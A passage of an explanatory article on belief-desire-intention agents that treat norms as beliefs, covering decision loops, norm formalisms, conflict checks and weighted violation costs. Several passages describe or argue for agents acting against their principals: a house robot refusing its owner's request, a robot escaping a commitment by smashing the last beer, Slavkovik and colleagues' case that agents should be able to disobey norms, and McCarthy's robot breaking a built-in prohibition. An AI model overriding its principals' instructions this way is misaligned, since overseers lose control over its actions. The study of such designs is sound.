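# Norms as beliefs in artificial agents: how obligations and prohibitions shape desires and intentions

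## How a belief-desire-intention agent decides, and what a norm adds

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a computer program that chooses its actions using three kinds of stored data: what it takes to be true (its beliefs), what it would like to bring about (its desires) and what it has committed to (its intentions). The terms come from everyday talk about people and reached computing through a theory of human action that the philosopher Michael Bratman published in 1987. The Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky described in the same year, was one of the first BDI programs. Engineers later used PRS and its successor dMARS for fault diagnosis on the space shuttle and for an air traffic management system that ran in trials at Sydney airport. The model is still in use, and *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and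 Omicini, 2025) reports that researchers now propose dozens of frameworks a year that combine it with machine learning.

A norm is a rule that makes something obligatory, prohibited or permitted for an agent under stated conditions. Examples include a speed limit and the custom of warning a colleague that you won't finish a job you promised to do. Programs that act among people or other programs often encounter norms, but the original BDI design doesn't include them. One way to add them is to store them among the agent's beliefs, where they can lead to new desires and restrict the agent's intentions without fully determining its actions. How this works depends on how the agent makes decisions.

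### Beliefs, desires, goals, intentions and plans

*Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a house robot whose owner asks it for a cold beer. The owner has already had two, the robot's battery is low, and the robot goes to its charging station instead of the fridge.

The robot's beliefs are the information it holds about its surroundings, itself and others, such as that the owner is on the sofa, there is beer in the fridge and the battery is nearly flat. Beliefs can be out of date or wrong. Desires are states of affairs that the robot would like to bring about, and they may clash. It can desire both to deliver the beer and to recharge, even if the battery will not last for both.

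The meaning of "goal" varies between papers. In *Normative rational agents* (Tufiş and Ganascia, 2012), a goal is a desire that the agent has selected to pursue, somewhere between a desire and an intention. *BDI Agent Architectures* (de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, 2020) treats goals and desires as the same thing.

An intention is a desire the agent has committed to. *Practical Reasoning Agents*, the lecture slides for a chapter of Michael Wooldridge's textbook *An Introduction to MultiAgent Systems*, gives Bratman's example. A person's desire to play basketball this afternoon competes with their other desires. Once they intend to play, the matter is settled and they normally stop weighing it against the others. A plan is a recipe for carrying out an intention: drive to the hall, dock, wait until the battery is full.

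A program could calculate the best action afresh at every moment from its beliefs and desires, so it is less obvious why it needs intentions. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, explain why with an example from air traffic. The wind may change while the system is calculating a landing sequence, and again while the aircraft are flying it. Under decision theory, the system would have to recalculate after each change, which may take longer than the situation lasts. A conventional program would carry out the first schedule to the end, whatever happened. A stored intention allows something in between. In the Sydney system, the program that sequenced the landings kept to its schedule until all the aircraft had landed, or until it no longer believed that the next one could make its assigned time.

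### The textbook loop

The slides develop the agent's decision procedure in stages. In its full form, with B, D and I standing for the current beliefs, desires and intentions, it runs as follows:

1. Perceive. The agent takes in a new percept, ρ. The robot registers the owner's request.
2. Revise beliefs: B := brf(B, ρ). The belief revision function combines the percept with the old beliefs. The robot now believes that its owner wants a beer.
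3. Generate options: D := options(B, I). From its beliefs and existing intentions the agent works out what it might pursue. These are candidate desires, proposals to which it has not committed itself. The robot has two, delivering the beer and recharging.
4. Filter: I := filter(B, D, I). This step is the intention filter. The agent drops intentions that have become unachievable or no longer worth their cost, keeps the others and adopts some of the candidates. The robot adopts recharging.
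5. Plan: π := plan(B, I). The agent finds a sequence of actions that would achieve what it intends.
6. Act. The agent carries out the first action in π, strikes it off the list, then perceives and revises its beliefs again.
7. Reconsider. A test, reconsider(I, B), determines whether the agent repeats steps 3 and 4 before its next action. If the rest of the plan no longer suits the situation, the agent makes a new one.

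The agent repeats steps 6 and 7 until the plan is empty, or until it believes that it has achieved its intention or that this is impossible. Then it starts the whole loop again.

Wooldridge's chapter *Intelligent Agents* requires that filter(B, D, I) ⊆ I ∪ D in step 4, so every intention the filter returns was either already an intention or one of the current candidates. An obligation therefore cannot become an intention unless something at step 3 has first turned it into a candidate desire. Otherwise, a norm can at most eliminate other candidates at the filter.

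The timing of step 7 also matters. Experiments by David Kinny and Georgeff, which both of Wooldridge's texts summarise, compared bold agents, which never stop to reconsider, with cautious ones, which reconsider after every action. Bold agents did better when the environment changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time reconsidering. Cautious agents tended to do better when it changed fast. If a norm comes into force halfway through a plan, a bold agent will update its beliefs but will not generate a desire from the norm until the plan has ended.

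The slides also use another beer-fetching robot to show a loophole in commitment. This robot keeps a commitment until it has fulfilled it or can no longer do so. When its owner asks for the last beer in the house, the robot fetches the bottle, smashes it on the way back and leaves, because the commitment is now impossible to fulfil and so lapses. The seven steps contain no rule against this behaviour. To treat it as wrong, the designer has to add a rule about how the robot may get rid of a commitment, and such a rule is a norm.

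### The event-driven interpreter

PRS and dMARS run on a different loop, which Rao and Georgeff set out in abstract form. It revolves around a queue of events. Some events come from outside, such as a message, and others arise within the agent, such as a change of belief or a new subgoal. Dignum, Morley and colleagues (2000), in *Towards socially sophisticated BDI agents*, start from a version with four main steps before they add norms to it:

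- Select events. The agent takes one or more events from the queue. PRS and dMARS take one at a time.
- Generate plan options. The agent searches its library of ready-made plans. Each plan has an invocation condition (the event it responds to), a context condition (what the agent must believe for the plan to be usable) and a body of actions and subgoals.
- Deliberate. The agent chooses among the plans it has found, by means of further plans written for that purpose or by a fixed strategy.
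- Update intentions. The agent adds the chosen plans to its intentions.

The agent then acts, collects new events and drops whatever has succeeded or become impossible. For the robot, the owner's request is an event. It might have one plan for fetching the beer, which requires the belief that there is beer in the fridge, and another for apologising and going to recharge, which requires the belief that the battery is low.

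The word "option" means different things in the two loops. In the textbook loop an option is a desire, and the agent considers how to satisfy it only at step 5. In the event-driven interpreter an option is a plan. The slides use the word in both senses. Options are equated with desires where the loop is presented, but a few pages later a PRS agent without plans has no options.

A norm that shapes "options" therefore has different effects in the textbook loop and the event-driven interpreter. Suppose the norm is that the robot must obey its owner. In the textbook loop, it can contribute a candidate desire, that the owner should have his beer, which the filter may then adopt or reject. In the event-driven interpreter, it can put an event in the queue, and the agent's response then depends on the plans the programmer has written for that event. As Dignum and colleagues point out, one such plan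 might be to evade a burdensome obligation, say by leaving the country. If the library has no plan for the event, the norm changes nothing, however firmly the agent believes in it. Tufiş and Ganascia add norms to the textbook loop, while Dignum and colleagues add them to the event-driven interpreter, so their proposals are not interchangeable even where the wording matches.

### The parts of a norm

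Tufiş and Ganascia take over a definition by Criado, Argente, Noriega and Botti in which a norm has six parts, ⟨M, A, E, C, S, R⟩. The robot's duty to obey could fill them like this:

| Part | Meaning | The robot's duty |
|---|---|---|
| M, modality | Obligation, prohibition or permission | Obligation |
| A, activation condition | What brings the norm into play | The owner makes a request |
| E, expiry condition | What ends it | The owner has the beer, or withdraws the request |
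| C, content | What the modality applies to | The robot brings the beer |
| S, sanction | What follows if the agent breaks the norm | A complaint to the manufacturer and a claim for reimbursement |
| R, reward | What follows if the agent satisfies it | None |

An obligation requires the norm's content, a prohibition rules it out and a permission allows it. An agent can do most things without a permission, but permissions serve as exceptions to prohibitions. In Tufiş and Ganascia's test for whether a plan is explicitly prohibited, a prohibition counts only if no permission covers the same plan.

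The general norm is a standing rule about requests. It produces a norm instance, a specific duty such as bringing this beer now, when the agent believes that the activation condition holds and the expiry condition does not. Because this depends on what the agent believes, a robot that mistakes a passing remark for a request will act on it even though nobody asked for anything.

### Norms with and without penalties

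Dignum and colleagues use "norm" more narrowly, to mean behaviour that benefits the group and is not enforced by direct punishment. Their example is an office where everyone starts work at 9 am. This is not a norm if people arrive then only because they take their children to school first. It becomes one when the office regards nine as the standard starting time. People then arrive at nine even in the school holidays, and the standard is itself a reason to do so, because it makes meetings easier to plan. Someone who always turns up at ten slowly becomes an outsider, and if enough people start coming at eight, the norm changes.

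An obligation, in this account, comes with a stated penalty, such as losing at least an hour's pay for being late more than three times in a week without good reason. It is also directed, meaning that one party owes something to another, and an organisation backs the penalty. An agent's obligations to the same party have to be consistent, but it can owe Bill one thing and Chris the opposite.

Dignum and colleagues distinguish obligations from norms because the two enter a decision differently. An agent can treat an obligation as a calculation and comply when the punishment multiplied by the chance of getting caught outweighs the burden of complying. They doubt that this calculation is usually the only consideration, since a decent society also has a norm that one meets one's obligations. An agent may reject that norm and still comply for fear of the penalty. Breaking a norm carries no penalty,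 and the agent decides whether to adopt it according to the benefits it sees.

Most later authors call both kinds norms. Tufiş and Ganascia include the sanction in their definition, and Slavkovik and colleagues hold that both legal and social norms have sanctions. This broad usage is convenient, but it makes it harder to tell whether an agent complies because of the penalty or because it has adopted the standard.

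### Making violation impossible, or leaving it to the agent

Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, ask how a designer can ensure that agents comply with a system's norms. *Ubi Lex Ibi Poena*, a paper on electronic institutions, distinguishes two ways to do this, regimentation and enforcement. Regimentation makes violation impossible. For example, a driverless taxi whose motor cuts out at 50 km/h cannot speed in a 50 km/h zone. The agent can decide whether to comply only under enforcement, which leaves the forbidden action possible but attaches consequences to it, such as a fine.

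Slavkovik and colleagues call regimented rules constraints and argue that an intelligent agent should be able to disobey a norm, meaning violate it intentionally. They say nobody can write constraints that fit every situation outside small, controlled environments. The taxi may be carrying a passenger in a medical emergency, or a robot guide dog may be told to go forward on a green light while a car is running the red. Disobedience can also show that an institution's rules need fixing. Their argument is conceptual, and they deliberately left out an implementation because they thought a toy system in a narrow domain would teach them nothing more about their proposal's weaknesses. Allowing disobedience also makes coordination harder, because norms help agents predict, with some reliability, what others will do. Regimentation is still appealing where a designer can foresee the cases.

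A designer can also regiment an agent from the inside, by using norms to remove every goal that would violate them. Dignum and colleagues reject this because the agent would then obey whenever it could, and they want obedience to be a motivated decision. They also don't let a norm produce an intention automatically, because it may conflict with another obligation. For example, an academic department's norm of attending the weekly seminar may clash today with an obligation to make a telephone call. They want explicit norms that the agent can reason about, partly because circumstances change and partly because it may have to deal with agents from systems with other norms.

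Anyone designing a norm-following BDI agent therefore has to answer three questions. The first is whether to store norms among the beliefs or separately, as in the BOID architecture, which adds obligations to the three original attitudes. The second is whether to apply norms when the agent generates options, when it filters them (Bratman's "filter of admissibility" already screens out options that clash with existing intentions), or when it chooses a plan. The third is how the agent can decide to break a norm that has already helped shape what it wants and intends.

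## What it means to hold a norm as a belief

Suppose the house robot stores "I must obey my owner" in the same place as "there is beer in the fridge". The program can add, correct or delete both entries in the same way. But the beer entry describes the fridge, and the robot can check it by looking. The obedience entry is about what the robot ought to do, so it is less clear what would make it true, or what the robot should do once it believes the entry.

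### Why call norms beliefs

Dignum and colleagues conclude that norms and obligations can be considered "a form of beliefs" because an agent's understanding of the ones that apply to itself and to others may be incomplete or incorrect, and because the ones it stores explicitly may change in a dynamic society.

The possibility of error is a better reason to store norms with an agent's beliefs than the possibility of change. Desires, intentions and plans also change, so change is a reason to store norms as data instead of fixing them in the program's code, but not specifically as beliefs. A new employee who thinks the office starts at ten, when it starts at nine, has made a mistake that a colleague can correct. Wanting it to start at ten would not be a mistake, even if it never did.

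The notation that Dignum and colleagues use also fits the view of norms as beliefs. They index each norm to a society, so a formula means that it is a norm of society x that p should be true when q is true. An agent can believe this claim about x, or be wrong about it, without belonging to x. For example, a supplier's scheduling program could use the belief that an office starts at nine to decide when to telephone, although the norm does not bind the supplier.

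An agent's norms can change even when the society's rules stay the same. *Normative KGP Agents*, by Sadri, Stathis and Toni, extends another logical model of agents so that an agent's obligations and prohibitions follow from its roles, and both the roles and the norms can change during its lifetime. An agent that stops being a courier, for example, loses a courier's duties, so it needs to keep track of its duties as it does its battery level.

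Dignum and colleagues say that agents hold norms as beliefs, but they do not build this into their design. They assume that the norms are fixed in advance and leave aside how agents would communicate or update them, whether an agent has adopted a norm, and what it should do if it concludes that following a norm would make matters worse. Their formal definition of a norm ranks possible worlds by their benefit to the society, regardless of what any agent thinks. The definition has no operator for belief, so it cannot express that an agent mistakenly believes something is a norm of its office. Even their account of the interpreter lists changes in norms, obligations and beliefs as separate triggers.

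### Four attitudes to one norm

"The agent knows the norm" can mean several things. The office that starts at nine shows how they differ:

| Attitude | The new employee | When she would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Believing that the norm exists | She believes that the office has a nine o'clock standard | The office dropped it last month |
| Believing that it applies now | She believes that it covers this morning | Today is a public holiday |
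| Believing that others expect compliance | She believes that her colleagues are counting on her to be there at nine | They have planned nothing before ten |
| Accepting it | She treats nine as the time when she ought to arrive | Does not arise |

Each of these can occur without the others. On a Sunday she believes the standard exists but not that it applies. On the last morning before Christmas she may believe it applies and also that nobody expects anyone to follow it. If management has dropped the standard and told only her, she knows it no longer exists, but her colleagues may still expect her at nine.

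Acceptance, which Dignum and colleagues call adoption, is a different kind of attitude from the beliefs in the first three rows. Evidence can correct those beliefs, but accepting a norm is not itself true or false, though it may be unwise or rest on a false belief. The employee can correctly hold all three beliefs and still see no reason to get up earlier. She may also arrive at nine every day because she wants a seat on the train, without accepting the standard.

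Here, a norm belief is a belief that a norm exists or that it applies to the agent. An agent that holds either belief must still decide whether to comply.

### Norm beliefs that stop short of a goal

Some agents are designed so that they can believe a norm without acting on it. One such design is the deliberative normative agent, which Dignum, Cristiano Castelfranchi and others proposed in 1999. Dignum and colleagues regard it as complementary to their own framework. These agents represent norms explicitly and can communicate them, adopt them and then use them as meta-goals, which are goals about the agent's own reasoning. A house robot with the goal of fetching a beer might have a meta-goal of leaving out any plan that crosses the neighbour's garden. Meta-goals can affect which goals and plans the agent generates and selects.

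In this design, communicating a norm is separate from adopting it, so an agent can learn about a norm from one agent and tell another about it without letting the norm influence its own goals. The proposal also defended "intelligent" violation of norms. It described how norms connect to the agent's other attitudes but gave no concrete procedure for deciding whether to comply.

EMIL-A, an architecture for simulating how norms spread through a population, divides the path into more stages. Andrighetto and Conte (2012), in *Cognitive dynamics of norm compliance. From norm adoption to flexible automated conformity*, describe three parts:

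- An epistemic module forms normative beliefs, their term for beliefs about norms.
- Norm adoption leads from normative beliefs to normative goals.
- Norm compliance leads from normative goals to their execution.

An agent built this way can stop after any stage. It may recognise a norm but find no reason to adopt it, or adopt the norm but fail to carry out the resulting goal. Andrighetto and Conte identify several alternative reasons for adoption and several pathways to compliance, so two agents with the same normative belief may adopt the norm for different reasons.

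The epistemic module must identify which things an agent sees and hears are norms. In *On the Immergence of Norms*, Andrighetto, Campenni and colleagues (2007) describe a module that lets an agent recognise existing norms, conform to them and, in at least one way, create new ones. They use "immergence" to mean an effect of society on the agent, the reverse of emergence.

In *The Immergence of Norms in Agent Worlds*, Conte, Andrighetto and Campennì (2009) define a norm more narrowly, as a prescriptive command that agents recognise, represent and reason about. They argue that earlier work treated norms either as regular behaviour or as obligations issued by authorities. Their definition makes belief part of what a norm is, which complicates the argument from error. One agent can still misread its society, but if every agent recognises the same command as binding, it is hard to say what they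 have all got wrong.

In *Cognitivizing “Norms”. Norm Internalization and Processing*, Castelfranchi (2013) objects to accounts in which norms only rule out some of an agent's possible actions or change how it evaluates them. He argues that norms also serve to induce goals, including ones that were "not at all" in the person's mind before. An owner who tells a robot to report breakages, for example, wants it to do something it would otherwise never have considered, not merely to avoid certain plans. If the robot accurately believes the norm but forms no goal from it, the norm has not served this purpose.

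### Obligatory, true and wanted

Let p stand for "the beer is delivered". The robot can believe that p is obligatory without believing p. When it goes to recharge, it believes both that p is obligatory and that p is false, and together these beliefs represent its own violation. If believing an obligation meant believing that it had been met, the robot could never recognise that it was about to break one. It would also have no reason to fetch the beer, since it would already believe that the beer had arrived.

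Believing that p is obligatory is also different from wanting p. The robot can believe that the robot next door must deliver a beer to its owner without caring whether it does. In principle, the robot can also believe that it has a duty itself without wanting to fulfil it, because the belief describes only the duty.

The two attitudes also respond differently to evidence. If the robot learns that the owner has withdrawn the request, it should stop believing that delivery is obligatory. A robot that simply wanted the owner to have his beer could still want that after the duty ended. A robot that stores a norm only as a desire cannot distinguish desires that came from a duty from those that did not, because it keeps no record of why it has them.

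### A logic of norms and beliefs

Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, work out much of what Dignum and colleagues left open. "Doxastic" means concerned with belief, and "deontic" means concerned with obligation. In their logic, norms can depend on what agents believe, and agents can have beliefs about norms.

They start from a weak system, Brian Chellas's Minimal Deontic Logic, and keep only a small part of it. In their notation, Or means that r is obligatory and Fr that r is forbidden, where r is a simple statement such as "the car moves to the right". An obligation can't have compound content such as "r or s", which avoids Ross's paradox, in which an obligation to post a letter implies an obligation to post it or burn it. They write an obligation to do two things as two obligations.

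Most norms have conditions. Engesser and Ciabattoni write O(r | e) for "r is obligatory given e" and F(r | c) for "r is forbidden given c". In their example, r means that the car moves right, e that an emergency vehicle is approaching from behind, and c that there is a cyclist to the right of the car. The car should move right for an emergency vehicle but not into a cyclist.

It might seem simpler to write such a norm as an ordinary "if e, then Or". In classical logic, however, an if-then statement is true whenever its first part is false. On an empty road, "if an emergency vehicle approaches, it is obligatory to block it" would then be true. Engesser and Ciabattoni avoid this by making each conditional norm a separate item that the designer lists explicitly. One rule connects it to the present situation:

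O(r | e) ∧ e → Or

If the conditional norm exists and its condition holds, the obligation is in effect. This step is called factual detachment, and prohibitions have a matching rule. It is the logical counterpart of making a norm instance, but it requires the condition to be true, whereas an agent makes a norm instance when it believes the condition is true.

When there is both an emergency vehicle and a cyclist, both norms detach, and the car faces both Or and Fr. In standard deontic logic this would be a contradiction, from which a classical reasoner can derive anything. Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic has no rule that derives a contradiction from Or and Fr. It represents the dilemma as two facts about the car's situation and leaves the choice to a later step.

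Each agent has a belief operator B, where Bφ means that the agent believes φ. The logic assumes that an agent's beliefs are consistent and that it knows what it does and does not believe. The authors acknowledge that this self-knowledge is a controversial assumption, but defend it for artificial agents that have full access to a consistent store of beliefs and reason perfectly about it. An agent may still be wrong about the world. Beliefs have no degrees, so an agent believes that a norm exists, believes that it does not, or leaves the question open.

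The operator allows norms with different standards of caution. F(r | Bc) forbids the car from moving right if it believes that a cyclist is there. F(r | ¬B¬c) forbids it from moving right if it cannot rule out a cyclist, so only this second norm applies when the car is unsure.

Detachment also works inside an agent's beliefs. If the car believes both the cautious norm and that a cyclist is possible, it believes that moving right is forbidden. But if the norm exists and the car has never learned of it, perhaps because the car comes from a country without that rule, then Fr is true even though BFr may be false. Dignum and colleagues' definitions could not express a prohibition that applies to an agent that doesn't believe in it.

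All of the four attitudes except acceptance now have a formula. BO(r | e) is the belief that a norm exists, and BOr is the belief that it is in effect. With a second belief operator for another road user, the logic can express that the car believes the other driver believes Or. This only approximates an expectation of compliance, since the other driver might think the car ought to move without expecting it to.

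### Choosing the least costly violation

The logic can describe a dilemma but does not resolve it, so Engesser and Ciabattoni define an optimisation problem to do that. The designer specifies which facts and beliefs are fixed, which decisions are open to the agent and which norms are relevant, and gives each norm a positive whole number as its weight. A conditional obligation O(r | e) is violated if the norm exists, e is true and r is false. A conditional prohibition F(r | c) is violated if the norm exists and both c and r are true. The best decision is the one for which the violated norms have the lowest total weight.

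This cost depends on whether one uses the facts or the agent's beliefs. The objective cost counts violations in the actual situation. The subjective cost considers every situation that is compatible with the agent's beliefs and takes the worst:

subjective cost of d = the highest cost of d in any situation the agent's beliefs allow

Engesser and Ciabattoni choose the worst case because they consider the best case unrealistic, and because an average would make sense only if the situations were equally likely.

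In the traffic example, the duty to make way has a weight of 1 and the prohibition on moving towards a cyclist has a weight of 2. The car correctly believes that an emergency vehicle is coming but has no belief about a cyclist.

| Decision | Objective cost, no cyclist | Objective cost, cyclist present | Subjective cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Stay | 1 | 1 | 1 |

From the car's point of view, it is best to stay. If there is a cyclist, staying is also objectively best. If there isn't, the car has blocked an emergency vehicle for no reason.

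Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the subjective and objective costs are the same for every decision if the problem meets three conditions. First, there must be at least one possible decision, and every possible decision must be consistent with the facts. Second, the problem must be local, meaning that the agent has a definite belief about whether each norm exists, that the content of each norm is either up to the agent or something it has a definite belief about, and that the conditions of norms refer only to the agent's own beliefs. Third, the problem must be truthful, meaning that the agent's beliefs about fixed matters are correct.

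They make the traffic example local by rewriting the norms. The car must now move right if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist, and must not move right if it can't rule one out. Both norms have a weight of 1. For the unsure car, the penalty is 0 for staying and 1 for moving, both subjectively and objectively.

The costs match because the norms changed, not because anything improved on the road. When no cyclist is there, the car still blocks the emergency vehicle, which violated the original norms but fully complies with the rewritten ones. The rewritten norms may well be fairer to the car, since they require only what it can work out, but the matching costs are not evidence that ambulances get through.

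A designer can give a specific norm priority over a general one by assigning it a higher weight. The sum also handles a simple contrary-to-duty obligation, which comes into force when the agent violates another obligation. An agent that violates both always incurs a larger total penalty than one that violates only the original obligation. Where many norms interact, the designer has to choose the weights carefully.

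The weights also settle, before the agent starts to reason, whether it accepts a norm. The logic keeps norm beliefs separate from motives, but the optimisation penalises the agent for breaking any relevant norm it believes to be in effect, so each such belief gives it a motive to comply. The agent can still break a norm to keep a weightier one, but it cannot believe in a norm and be indifferent to it, unlike the employee who sees no reason to get up earlier.

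For local problems, Engesser and Ciabattoni show how to translate the decision efficiently into weighted partial MaxSAT, a standard problem in which a solver must satisfy some constraints and may break others for a penalty. Good solvers already exist. Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented the translation, so nobody has measured how well it would perform with a realistic number of norms.

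### A wrong belief about a private road

The following example uses Engesser and Ciabattoni's definitions but is not taken from their work. A delivery robot has a parcel for a house that it can reach only by a certain road. It has an obligation of weight 3 to enter the road and deliver the parcel. It also believes that the road is private and that entering is therefore forbidden, with a weight of 5. In fact, the road is public and there is no prohibition.

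| Decision | Cost according to the robot's beliefs | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Enter and deliver | 5 | 0 |
| Stay out | 3 | 3 |

The robot believes that entering is both obligatory and forbidden. These beliefs are consistent because the logic allows dilemmas. The robot stays out, which it believes has a cost of 3. The actual cost is also 3, because it has failed to deliver the parcel, whereas entering would actually have cost nothing.

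The problem is local, because the robot has a definite belief about each norm and decides for itself whether to enter. Its belief that entering is prohibited is false, so it fails the condition of truthfulness. The robot weighed its norms correctly, and it could not have learned that the road was public by reasoning differently. If the delivery had a weight of 6, the robot would have decided to enter while still believing that entering was prohibited.

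If the robot did not know whether entry was forbidden, the worst case would still be a loss of 5, and it would still stay out. The rule therefore makes an unsure robot behave like a convinced one. An unsure robot has an obvious reason to check the map, but it can consider this only if the designer has included checking among its possible decisions.

Rewriting the prohibition in terms of belief would make the two penalties equal, as it did for the car. Suppose the norm were "do not enter a road that you believe to be private". The robot believes the road is private, so the prohibition would actually apply, and both penalties for entering would be 5. The robot's mistake about the road would create a real duty to stay off it, and the customer would still not have the parcel.

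If the robot reads a sign marking the road as public, it can drop the belief that entry is forbidden. The believed cost of entering then falls from 5 to 0, and the robot delivers the parcel without anyone changing its weights or its plans. This is the practical advantage of storing the prohibition as a belief. But Engesser and Ciabattoni take the agent's beliefs as given in each problem, and Dignum and colleagues do not cover how norms are updated, so a designer would have to find the procedure for revising the belief elsewhere.

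## How believed norms produce candidate desires

An agent that believes a norm needs a rule to turn that belief into something to pursue. Tufiş and Ganascia add such a rule to the textbook agent loop. Their agent updates its beliefs, works out which norms now apply to it and adds a desire for each one. Dignum and colleagues instead let a norm trigger plans through a deontic event, an internal signal that an obligation or norm now applies.

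### From message to desire

Suppose the house robot's owner sends it a message: once he has gone out, it must keep the front door locked until he is back. For simplicity, Tufiş and Ganascia assume that norms arrive in messages like this one, from a sender the agent trusts as an authority. When the belief revision function finds that a percept is about a norm, it stores the norm in the Abstract Norm Base, a list of the general norms in force around the agent. The entry has the six parts described earlier:

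⟨obligation, owner has gone out, owner is back, front door locked, complaint, no reward⟩

The robot has not yet committed itself to the norm. It first has to instantiate it, using a bridge rule. This is an inference rule whose premises and conclusion belong to different stores of data:

- Abstract Norm Base: ⟨M, A, E, C, S, R⟩
- Beliefs: A, and not-E
- Conclusion, for the Norm Instance Base: ⟨M, C⟩

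If the robot believes that the owner has gone out and is not back, it records the instance ⟨obligation, front door locked⟩. The pseudocode is more lenient than the rule, because it requires only that the robot does not believe E (here, that the owner is back). A robot that saw the owner leave and has no belief about whether he is back would have the obligation under the pseudocode but not under the rule.

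Two more bridge rules perform the internalisation, which turns the norm into one of the agent's own desires:

- ⟨obligation, C⟩ in the Norm Instance Base gives a desire for C.
- ⟨prohibition, C⟩ in the Norm Instance Base gives a desire for not-C.

The robot now has a candidate desire that the front door be locked. If the owner had forbidden it to let the cat out, the desire would be that the cat not be outside. Unlike obligations and prohibitions, permissions don't produce desires.

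Tufiş and Ganascia change only the agent's desires, because they expect the loop to pass the effect on to its intentions. In 2012 they considered this sufficient, but in *A Normative Extension for the BDI Agent Model* (2014) they present it more cautiously, as a choice for the initial stage of their work. By then they had built the agent with Jade and Jadex, two tools for programming agents, and kept its norms in a separate XML file.

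The Norm Instance Base is described as holding norms that the agent has adhered to, but the bridge rule instantiates any norm whose conditions the agent believes to be met, whether or not the agent accepts it. The agent therefore cannot act like the employee who knows about the nine o'clock standard but sees no reason to get up earlier. It can refuse a norm only if the norm conflicts with something else, so which norms it refuses depends heavily on how it detects conflicts.

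### Checking for conflicts

Tufiş and Ganascia adapt their check from NoA, an architecture by Martin Kollingbaum and Timothy Norman. NoA compares a new norm with the norms an agent already has, and Tufiş and Ganascia also compare it with the agent's intentions.

The check looks at the plans that would satisfy the new obligation. A plan is consistent with the active norms if it meets both of these conditions:

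- (forbidden effects − permitted effects) ∩ effects of the plan = ∅
- obligatory effects ∩ effects that the plan negates = ∅

The plan must not bring about anything forbidden, unless a permission covers it, and must not undo anything obligatory. Suppose the robot is already forbidden to make loud noises and obliged to keep the cat flap open. It has three ways to lock the front door:

| Plan | Brings about | Undoes | Consistent with the active norms? |
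|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the bolt | Door locked | Nothing | Yes |
| Slam the door so that the latch catches | Door locked, loud noise | Nothing | No |
| Arm the alarm system | Door locked | Cat flap open | No |

An obligation is strongly consistent if every plan for it passes the check, weakly consistent if at least one does, and strongly inconsistent if none does. Here the obligation is weakly consistent. It would be strongly inconsistent if the bolt were broken, and strongly consistent if the bolt were the only way to lock the door. If the robot has no plans for an obligation, that obligation is both strongly consistent and strongly inconsistent, because any statement about "every plan" is true when there are none.

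The pseudocode internalises a norm if it is "consistent" but does not specify whether weak consistency is enough. If the norm must be strongly consistent, the robot has to treat the locked door as a conflict even though it could turn the bolt. Weak consistency seems more sensible, but the resulting desire is only for a locked door and does not record which plan passed the consistency check. The planning step in the loop uses beliefs and intentions, not norms, so the robot could still slam the door.

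The check against intentions has a more serious problem. In prose, Tufiş and Ganascia require that a new plan must not negate the effects of the plans for the agent's current intentions. In their formula, they require that the two plans have no effects in common:

for every intention i, effects(πᵢ) ∩ effects(p) = ∅

Here πᵢ is the plan for intention i and p is the new plan. Suppose the robot already intends to secure the house, which includes locking the front door. Turning the bolt supports this intention and is consistent with it by the prose definition, but is inconsistent by the formula because both plans lock the door. If the robot instead intends to air the hall by keeping the front door open, turning the bolt defeats that intention, yet it is consistent by the formula because the plans share no effect.

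The formula is probably a mistake, since the corresponding formula for norms does use negated effects. The 2014 paper repeats both the prose and the formula. The prose is the version to follow when programming the agent.

### Settling a conflict by its worst consequence

If a norm fails the check, the agent compares what would happen if it followed the norm with what would happen if it didn't. Tufiş and Ganascia take this method from Ganascia's work on ethical conflicts.

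The agent starts with its available plans, which may contradict one another. It looks for maximal non-conflicting subsets, which are groups of actions whose consequences are compatible, where adding any other action would create a contradiction. It derives the consequences from rules among its beliefs. For example, if feeding a child makes the child healthy, and a healthy child survives, then survival is a consequence of feeding.

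One option is worse than another when it has a consequence that is worse than at least one of the other's consequences, and each of the other's remaining consequences is either less bad than this one or not comparable with it. A single very bad consequence can therefore decide the comparison, and the agent doesn't weigh benefits against it or consider how likely it is. If following the norm is the better option, the agent internalises the norm. Otherwise, the agent breaks it.

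Tufiş and Ganascia found it hard to devise a quantifiable evaluation, so they illustrate the design with an episode from "The Robot and the Baby", a short story by the computer scientist John McCarthy. A household robot, R781, has a built-in prohibition on loving babies. Travis, who is 23 months old, is ill and hungry, and his mother neglects him. When the robot tells her that Travis needs love, she tells it to love him itself. The robot treats her command as an obligation that starts at once and has no end.

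R781 can heal the baby, Travis, only by feeding him, and its plan for feeding him requires it to love him. It therefore has two maximal non-conflicting subsets, one in which it loves, feeds and heals Travis and another in which it does not love him. It believes that not loving someone has worse consequences than healing them (the 2012 version compares not loving someone with that person not dying). The robot breaks the prohibition on loving Travis and, in the story, disguises itself as a human to simulate love.

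The episode illustrates how the steps fit together, but it doesn't show that the agent makes good decisions, because its designers wrote the decisive comparison into its beliefs. With the opposite belief, the same procedure would have left Travis unfed. Tufis and Ganascia (2015), in *Grafting norms onto the BDI agent model*, again use a science-fiction scenario and still consider an evaluation hard to imagine.

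### Degrees of belief and desire

R781 either has a belief or lacks it, and the same is true of its desires. Tufiş and Ganascia took their definition of a norm and adapted their instantiation rule from the n-BDI architecture, which by contrast gives beliefs, desires and intentions a degree between 0 and 1. Despite the similar names, n-BDI is a different design from NBDI and ν-BDI.

*Towards a Normative BDI Architecture for Norm Compliance* (Criado, Argente and colleagues, 2010) describes a version of n-BDI in which the agent consists of several "contexts", each with its own logic, connected by bridge rules. Two of them deal with norms. The Norm Acquisition Context recognises which general norms are in force, and the Norm Compliance Context holds the active instances and determines which of them to obey. The paper treats recognition as a black box whose input may be messages about norms or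 observations, such as what most agents do or what they are sanctioned for.

In the 2010 version an agent can have both a positive and a negative desire about the same thing. Their degrees may not add up to more than 1, so an agent cannot want something more than it tolerates it. Let δ⁺ and δ⁻ be the strengths of the positive and negative desires for C, and ρ the degree of an active obligation to achieve C. Internalisation changes both desires:

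- new δ⁺ = max(ρ, δ⁺)
- new δ⁻ = min(δ⁻, 1 − max(ρ, δ⁺))

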